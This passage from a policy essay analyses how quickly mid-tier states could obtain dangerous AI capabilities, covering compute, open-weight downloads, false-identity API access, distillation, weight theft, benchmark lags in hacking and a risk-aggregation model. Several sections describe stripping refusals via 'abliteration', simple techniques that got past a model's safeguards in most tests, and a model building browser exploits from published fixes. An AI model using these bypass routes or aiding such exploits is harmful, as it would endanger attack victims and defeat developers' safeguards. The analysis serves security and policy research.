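| The 7,984 H100s shipped from India, for 100 days | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years | 1 year | 7 months |

The top row is speculative, because nobody knows whether any of these rates will last a decade. But the table shows that a budget gap gives little protection when *g* is high. Having a tenth as much compute delays a state by only one year at 10× and about seven months at 60×.

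Cheaper hardware would shorten the wait from 4.2 years to 3.2 if price performance keeps doubling every two years and the state spends the same sum on up-to-date chips. The requirement in dollars would then fall by a factor of 1.4*g* a year. A state under sanctions may not get that benefit, because it pays smugglers' prices and takes whatever chips it can find.

Growth in frontier training runs lengthens the wait for capabilities that have yet to appear. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, a little below the fivefold rate for recent language models. If the capability first appeared a year later, in a run four times as large, the state would need another ln(4)/ln(g) years to close the gap, which is 1.3 years at 3× and four months at 60×. If it first appeared at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size suggested earlier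 for an undisclosed run in late 2026, the state would wait 6.8 years at 3×, 3.2 years at 10× or 1.8 years at 60×.

The formula covers only compute, but a state also needs data and engineers who can keep a large cluster working. It must also run experiments before the final training run. If those experiments take half of its compute, the wait grows by about eight months at 3× and two months at 60×. Still, the example budget is not absurdly small. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong Chinese model released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though DeepSeek had years of experience by then.

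Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this lag the "critical period", when governments can prepare. Governments may have less time to prepare than the formula suggests, because developers do not always discover what a model can do when they finish training it, and costs keep falling in the meantime.

### Why estimates of progress differ so much

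*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the range of published estimates for *g* as 3× to 60× a year. The estimates vary partly because data are sparse and because researchers measured different things.

The low figure comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several other well-known figures close to theirs, including a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

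The high figure comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a lead author of the draft treaty on superintelligence discussed earlier. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. Across scores, the compute needed fell by a median of 16× a year. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was about 60×.

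Scher's figures include gains from post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. They also measure how fast the training compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know the goal is attainable and can train on the outputs of models that have reached it. Scher checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold a year, though this estimate comes from a single pair of models.

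The method is very noisy, with rates for individual scores ranging from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest rate came from a trend line that started with Grok 3, which used a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with an estimated tenth of the compute. Training methods had not become ten times more efficient in that week. A commenter suggested that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both trained with unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, might explain the whole result. Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the commenter withdrew that objection.

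Other problems probably inflate Scher's figures. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which takes more compute each time they run but hardly shows up in estimates of training compute. Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho now estimates progress at about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He also acknowledges a weakness in his earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have biased the estimates substantially in either direction.

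The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is lower, at about 2.5× a year. It pools four estimates. The main one tracks the compute needed to run a model that achieves a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, because Tadepalli wants to know how many automated researchers a given stock of chips could support. That measure is more useful for estimating how many copies of a model a state could run than when it could train one. Tadepalli also notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

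A mid-tier state that trains its own model is catching up and can use any post-training method that others have made public, so a rate of 3× is probably too low for it. Even the commenter who criticised Scher's method agreed. Ho's and Scher's central guesses of 10× and 20× imply that the state with 1,000 chips would wait 1.5 to 2 years. But the evidence is weak enough that the true wait could be under one year or over six.

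### Whether gains at large scale help small budgets

A rate of 10× a year compounds to a millionfold in six years, roughly the time between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the two models' algorithms differ enough to explain a factor of a million, and thinks better training data accounts for much of it. Developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with other models. In one early case, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its larger teacher model's ability with 3% of the training compute. A state could copy that approach if it had access to a good teacher model. Matching the leading companies' purchases of training data, which run to billions of dollars, would be harder.

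The other explanation is less favourable to small budgets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade, and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. A full set of changes made training only about 8 times as efficient, rather than the 22 times expected if their savings had multiplied. Even after including improvements they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

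Much of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. They then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, which was well below that year's largest budgets, and could explain a total gain of 3,360-fold. Nearly all of that came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones.

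*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found a similarly slow rate in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Efficiency at that scale improved by about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 2.2× including better data. If those rates applied to the state with 1,000 chips, it would wait almost ten years, or almost six with the data gains.

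They probably don't apply, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the example state has three million times as much. The state's compute budget is also about thirty times the level to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so it can exploit both large improvements they identified. Scale would hold the state back only if future improvements worked well at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and much less well at 3 × 10²⁴. Nobody has published experiments that could settle that, and the existing ones already require extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

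In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this possibility, as a thought experiment rather than an estimate. Let *A* stand for the quality of algorithms and *T* for training compute. Capability is A × T while *A* is smaller than *T*, but once *A* reaches *T*, capability stays at T² until compute grows. A state with a fixed budget would then hit a limit that better algorithms could not raise. The appendix also suggests a different reason for the pattern: researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their budgets kept growing. If so, researchers who are short of chips might find methods that suit small budgets. China's success with limited compute fits that explanation, although its companies may also have learned from American models.

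### Models that need little compute to begin with

The state starts a hundredfold or more behind on general-purpose models, but some specialised biological models have no such gap. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took. One H100 at 40% of peak speed could do that in about three days, and the state's 1,000 chips in about four minutes. Later biological models may need far more, but even a thousandfold increase would take only a thirtieth of the state's compute budget.

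Predicting a protein's shape, as AlphaFold does, is a long way from making a pathogen. Pilz and colleagues are more worried about models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts, which they think could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The waiting-time formula gives a wait of zero for such a model, so the remaining constraints are data, biological expertise and laboratory work. States can often supply all three more easily than terrorists can. If specialised models turn out to provide serious uplift, meaning a real increase in an actor's chance of carrying out an attack, the compute gap will not protect anyone from a government with a biological weapons programme.

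The general-purpose models needed for a given level of performance are also getting smaller. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, analysed more than 5,000 open language models on a public leaderboard and found that the size needed to average 35% across six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the computing needed for disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, based on the scale of past campaigns. Ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip, would be enough for any of the campaigns studied and cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures took more compute than any of these campaigns, so limiting compute enough to block them would also block a good deal of legitimate science.

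This is weaker evidence about catastrophe than it first appears. A small model is cheap to run but may have been expensive to train, so smaller models do not necessarily mean lower training costs. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, and even a high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model is useful. Puri also assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the campaigns, and concedes that this is not fully proven. Above all, none of the simulated campaigns would kill millions of people. They show that a state needs very little hardware to commit fraud or spread propaganda with AI, but a pandemic weapon might require abilities that small models lack.

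### Absolute and relative danger

How much a two-year wait matters depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute capability or from its capability relative to other models. The danger from a model that helps with a pathogen depends mostly on absolute capability, because a better model elsewhere does not protect the victims unless someone uses it for defence. The relevant number is then the time the state takes to reach a fixed level of capability. That time is finite for every plausible value of *g*, except in the extreme case where algorithms stop helping without more compute. This favours the diffusion argument, because the leader's later progress does not change the level the state has to reach.

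Other dangers depend on how a state's AI compares with its opponent's. A state that wants to win a war with AI, or break into networks protected by a stronger model, has to beat an opponent who is also improving. Heim and Pilz illustrate this with a more dangerous "Capability Y", which the leader has already reached by the time a secondary actor gets X. However long the state waits, it will still be behind, and if the leader's spending grows faster than its own, it will fall further behind each year. The marginality argument is much stronger for these dangers, because the state always acquires capabilities years after its opponent did.

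## Getting dangerous capabilities without training a model

At the central estimates of algorithmic progress, a government with 1,000 chips would wait one and a half to two years before it could match a model trained with a hundred times as much compute. It could get a model from someone else much sooner. It might download one that a company has published, use a company's online service under a false name, train its own model on a stronger model's answers, or steal a model's weights. The second premise, that dangerous capabilities reach other states too late to matter, has to hold for all four routes.

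### Why running a model takes so few chips

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six operations per token for every active parameter, meaning every parameter the model uses for that token. Two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct the parameters. Running the finished model takes only the first two. The number of tokens makes a larger difference, because training processes trillions of them, while a user needs to process only their own.

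Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B, for example, has 22 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Generating each token takes about 2 × 22 billion, or 4.4 × 10¹⁰, operations. In British government tests described below, one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack can use up to 100 million tokens. An attempt of that length with this model would take 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a millionth of the training compute. This estimate leaves out the extra work of handling long texts, but even if it were ten times too low, the attempt would take about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute.

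Memory is usually the tighter constraint, because the chips have to hold all of a model's parameters, including the inactive ones. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, is built on a base of 700 billion parameters, which would take up 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each could hold the model and leave room for its working memory. At the price of the Indian shipment to Russia, the 16 chips would cost about $540,000. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a lower figure of 320 billion parameters, which would fit in one server. A model with three trillion parameters, about the largest that anyone has published, would need at least 38 H100s, which would cost about $1.3 million at the same price.

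Smaller models run on a gaming PC. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Export controls on data-centre chips won't stop a government from buying gaming cards.

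Running many copies is much more demanding. The 7,984 H100s in the Indian shipment could hold about 500 copies of a 700-billion-parameter model. Each copy can work on many requests at once, but every request takes some of the chips' time. OpenAI had about 200 times as much compute as that shipment at the end of 2025. Comparing chips by operations per second also understates the disadvantage of old hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that newer chips' gains in running models can be much larger than their gains in operations per second.

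How much the number of model copies a state can run matters depends on the task. A weapons team that wants an expert assistant needs a few copies at most, which a mid-tier state can easily afford. A state that wanted to search all of another country's software for flaws, or automate its own research, would be competing with rivals who can run hundreds of times as many copies.

### Downloading open weights

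A state that downloads a model has the whole model, can keep it indefinitely, and can use it without anyone seeing how. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It got them from the public website Hugging Face and ran them on rented cloud servers. A sanctioned state could do the same with smuggled chips or servers rented through a front company, and it would need a few competent engineers.

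Once the weights are released, the developer can't take them back. Z.ai announced several layers of protection for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters list them as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. The first two work only if whoever runs the model also runs them, and a hostile user wouldn't. The training to refuse is part of the weights, but it is easy to undo. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing.

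Attackers often don't need to go that far. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but CAISI's findings on the earlier model are consistent with it.

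Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how one such model, GLM-5.3, built exploits for the Firefox browser by working backwards from published security fixes. Developers of open-source software often publish these fixes before they reach users. The exploits needed only one click from the victim, and the model built them for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. This is serious help for a hacker, but it is far from the ability to kill millions of people.

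### Using a commercial service under a false identity

The strongest models that companies sell access to are better than any whose weights they publish, and a customer needs no AI chips of its own to use them. A sanctioned state would need a foreign means of payment and someone outside the country to open an account. The price is no obstacle, since 100 million tokens with an Anthropic model from early 2026 cost about $85.

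The developer, however, can monitor conversations, block dangerous requests, ban the customer or withdraw the model at any time. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Customers using a false identity therefore face more checks for the most dangerous models. CAISI switches off some of these safeguards when it measures American models, so its scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them.

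A state that used an American service for a biological weapons programme would also risk exposure, because it would be sending its questions to an American company that might recognise them and tell the US government. Such services suit work that looks innocent, such as programming or translation. For anything that would alarm the developer, a slightly weaker model on the state's own chips is probably more useful.

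### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. A state could download a 32-billion-parameter model and train it on that much text, which would take 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion operations, or about 8 × 10²⁰. Sixteen H100s could do this in a day and a half.

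A distilled copy is worse than the original. On a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, while its distilled copies scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use. Distillation alone probably can't teach a model to reason well across many kinds of task, which usually takes large-scale trial and error by the model itself. Ho's weak guess is that distillation cuts the compute a company needs severalfold, but not tenfold. The savings can be much larger for someone who wants only a narrow capability, as a weapons programme easily could.

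A developer can ban the accounts that collect its model's answers, or sell its best models only to selected customers, but it can't recall answers already collected. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, and Ho writes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. All three have published open-weight models. If the accusation is right, a mid-tier state can get some of the benefit of distilling an American model by downloading a Chinese one, without opening any false accounts.

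### Theft of weights

Theft is the only route that could give a state the frontier models themselves, including unreleased ones, so its lag could be close to zero. The developer could not monitor the stolen copy or switch it off, and the state could train it to stop refusing requests. The state would need about as many chips as for an open-weight model of the same size, plus engineers to rebuild the software that runs it. Rebuilding that software could be difficult if the developer had designed the model around its own chips.

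The hard part of stealing a model is getting in and staying undetected. Katzke and Futerman think sophisticated states may be able to do this despite stringent security, but there is too little public evidence to estimate the chance. Copying the data is easier. A three-terabyte file takes less than seven hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, though a transfer that large ought to be noticeable. A single theft yields only one model, which falls behind as the developer trains the next, but this hardly matters to a state that wants a fixed capability, such as help with a pathogen.

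### How far behind downloadable models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed measurements of AI models' hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. That lag is down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

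One of the two kinds of test AISI used is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen are pitched at a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 at an apprentice, 19 at a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight at an expert. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

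The other test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. The network also has no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

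Open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

CAISI got a longer lag, of about 8 months, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

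pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model closest in ability. For DeepSeek V4 Pro this was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month as DeepSeek V4 Pro, would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

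Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from around three in October 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another such index and counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

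Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | General | 2 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, at release | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
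| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included unpublished tests, which developers can't train for. The choice can make a large difference. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public set of school competition math problems, close to the 99.5% scored by Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview. But on an unpublished test of translating programs from one language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. A test can no longer separate the best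 models once they get nearly everything right. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single set of benchmarks can measure the gap over several years, since each set belongs to the period when it was designed.

The lag also tends to be longer on long tasks, as it was on AISI's simulated network. Small weaknesses add up when a model has to get 32 steps right in a row. A catastrophic attack would presumably be a long task too, so the short-task figures probably understate how long it would take before a state could carry one out.

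Most of these comparisons also start from a public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the lag is measured from a capability's first appearance at the frontier, released or not, it is longer than the published figures by however long the developer kept the model private. Open-weight developers also have models before they release them, but this delay can be short. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days before it published the weights.

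None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, which matters more for mass death than hacking does. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct. The general lag is the best available substitute for a direct measure, though a rough one.

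### Whether the largest jumps spread as quickly

A short average lag is weak evidence that open-weight models will soon match the newest capabilities. Researchers can measure a lag only once an open-weight model has caught up, so the average leaves out any advance that none has matched yet. If open-weight models matched nine advances in four months each but had still not matched a tenth advance after a year, the measured average would be four months, even if the tenth was the only dangerous one.

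In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen, but AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks after that, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important general benchmarks.

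Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models managed this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

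The gap was smaller on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the top American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try again cheaply, at least against a small and badly defended network.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai had let it practise hacking in controlled environments, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Fasano and colleagues think that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Anthropic announced it. Barry's estimate of a six to seven month lag, however, puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier in January or February,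 before Mythos Preview came out, so on that index it had not caught up. GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, but less reliably. Even so, less than half a year after the largest jump on record, anyone with two servers could run a model that reproduced an important part of it.

One case is not enough to show that the next jump will spread as fast, especially as Z.ai trained for this ability on purpose. By contrast, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot later removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test, modestly below the 90.5% for a version without these measures, and it was still better at hacking than its predecessor. A state with its own hackers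 could also try to train the missing skills back in. Even so, the lag in a dangerous ability can grow while the general lag shrinks, if developers choose to hold that ability back.

### Dependence on Chinese companies

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so what other states can download depends on what Chinese companies publish and what Beijing allows. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. In October 2026 China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools for discovering software flaws. The rules might not stop a company from publishing a general-purpose model that is good at both.

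Companies also switch between open and closed models for commercial reasons. Ho notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of moving toward them. Meta, once the leading American advocate of open weights, has also wavered.

If every Chinese company stopped publishing open-weight models, mid-tier states could still use American ones. Raschka found that the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December 2026, so open-weight models' lag behind the frontier would rise from about three months to about six. It would grow further only if American companies stopped as well. States could also keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded.

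A defender of the marginality argument could reply that this lets the two frontier states control what everyone else gets. That is a fair point about future models, and it supports concentrating on Washington and Beijing. But it does not support the second premise, because the two governments have not used that control to keep capabilities from spreading. A mid-tier state can now get most of the public frontier's capabilities within two to eight months, for the price of a few servers. The premise can hold only for abilities that open-weight models fail to copy, or that defenders can make harmless in those months.

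## How risk grows with the number of holders, and what defence can offset

If other states can get most of the public frontier's capabilities within months, the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe keeps growing. The added risk depends on how likely each actor is to cause one and how much of the danger defenders can remove in time.

### Adding up the chances

Suppose that each holder *i* of a dangerous capability causes a catastrophe in a given year with probability pᵢ, and that the holders act independently. The chance that all of them get through the year safely is the product of their separate chances, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

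P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means "multiply over all holders". Nobody knows the real probabilities, and all the numbers below are illustrative.

If the United States and China each have a 2% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96% a year. If every other state that holds the capability has a 0.1% chance, forty of them have a combined risk of 3.92%, so it would take 41 to exceed the risk from the two leaders. Adding Russia, Iran and North Korea to the two leaders would raise the total from 3.96% to 4.25%. Halving the risk from just one leader would lower the total by more than three times as much.

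The counter-argument is therefore right that every extra holder adds risk, but on these numbers the followers add little. The result changes quickly with the follower's probability:

| Each follower's yearly chance | Followers needed to overtake the leaders | Risk added by three followers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 405 | 0.03 points |
| 0.1% | 41 | 0.3 points |
| 0.5% | 9 | 1.4 points |
| 1% | 5 | 2.9 points |
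| 2% | 3 | 5.6 points |

The three revisionist states are marginal only if each is at least ten times less dangerous than a leader, and probably twenty times, whereas a gap of no more than a factor of two or so is needed for them to matter a great deal. Either view is defensible, because a follower has weaker systems but may also run its laboratories less carefully or want AI's help with a weapons programme.

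Non-state groups could hold dangerous models too. If 10,000 groups could run one and each had a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined risk would be 9.5%, more than twice that of the leaders. This is a strong reason to worry about diffusion, but not about North Korea in particular, which would be one holder among thousands.

Severity can matter even more than probability. Suppose the leaders' 2% is the chance of a loss of control that kills all eight billion people, while a follower's 0.1% is the chance of an attack that kills ten million. Each leader then accounts for 160 million expected deaths a year and each follower for 10,000, so 32,000 followers would match the two leaders. If a follower could cause a pandemic that killed a billion people, 320 would be enough. This adjustment is unnecessary if all these events count as equally catastrophic.

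The formula also assumes that the followers' risks are independent, which is unrealistic if many states run the same downloaded model. In the extreme case, where the model fails for everyone or for no one, 41 followers are no more dangerous than one, and their combined risk is 0.1%. In a milder and more plausible case, somebody publishes a model good enough to guide an attack in one year out of ten, and each follower then has a 1% chance of carrying one out. Each still has a 0.1% chance on average, and the combined risk from all 41 is 3.4%, not far below the 4.0% for independent risks. But the publisher could remove the entire 3.4% by withholding the model, which again favours concentrating on the frontier states if the publisher is in one of them.

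Holders can also make each other more dangerous. If a new national project frightened the two leaders into cutting corners, so that each one's risk rose from 2% to 2.1%, the total would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, twice what the newcomer adds by itself.

### Best shots and weakest links

A public good is something everyone can enjoy without using it up and from which nobody can be excluded, such as a stable climate. Whose effort matters in providing one depends on how contributions combine. Traditional economic theory assumes that they add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. The amount of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. The amount of a best-shot good equals the largest contribution, as when one person's success is enough for everybody.

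The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to international problems. The Resources article *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, which draws on Barrett's work, gives an approaching asteroid as an example of a best-shot problem, because one country could deflect it for everyone. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts, the disease might still exist. Somalia had a functioning government at the time. According to the article, eradication would be unlikely to succeed today.

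Hirshleifer expected best-shot goods to suffer most from free riding, since everyone can hope that someone else will make the effort, and the experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed this. Asteroid defence is an exception because the stakes are so high that a single country would willingly pay the full cost. Weakest-link goods did better in theory and in the laboratory, but that depends on everyone wanting the good and being able to supply it, which may not be true of hostile or failed states.

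AI safety includes several kinds of public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, treat a breakthrough in verifying how AI systems behave as a best-shot good, because others could adopt it once it existed. They treat basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link good, needed wherever anyone develops or uses AI. Common standards take a combined effort, because otherwise developers will move to wherever the rules are loosest. AI Impacts (2016) adds another of Barrett's categories, mutual restraint, which depends on countries not doing something. It includes refraining from a race to superintelligence in this category, along with not using nuclear weapons.

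In the probability formula, the weakest link is whoever has the highest pᵢ, which in the example is a leader rather than the poor or lawless countries people usually have in mind when they call AI safety a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues concede that most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries. The third premise of the marginality argument is that defenders with stronger systems can contain the capabilities others acquire. This premise treats defence as a best-shot good, so it holds only if one excellent defender can make up for every weak link.

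### When well-meaning holders misjudge

More holders also means more chances for an honest mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine *N* agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing dangerous research. The step has a true value V\*, which is negative, but each agent sees V\* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent wrongly concludes that the step is worthwhile with probability

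p = 1 − F(−V\*)

and the chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With V\* = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The chance that somebody goes ahead is then 29% with two agents, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to care about friendly states as well as hostile ones. A careful new developer in Japan or France would still be one more agent who might misjudge whether to publish a model's weights, and once one developer has published, the others' caution achieves little. For example, Moonshot decided to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro after Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3. The example fits only partly, because commercial motives probably influenced both companies.

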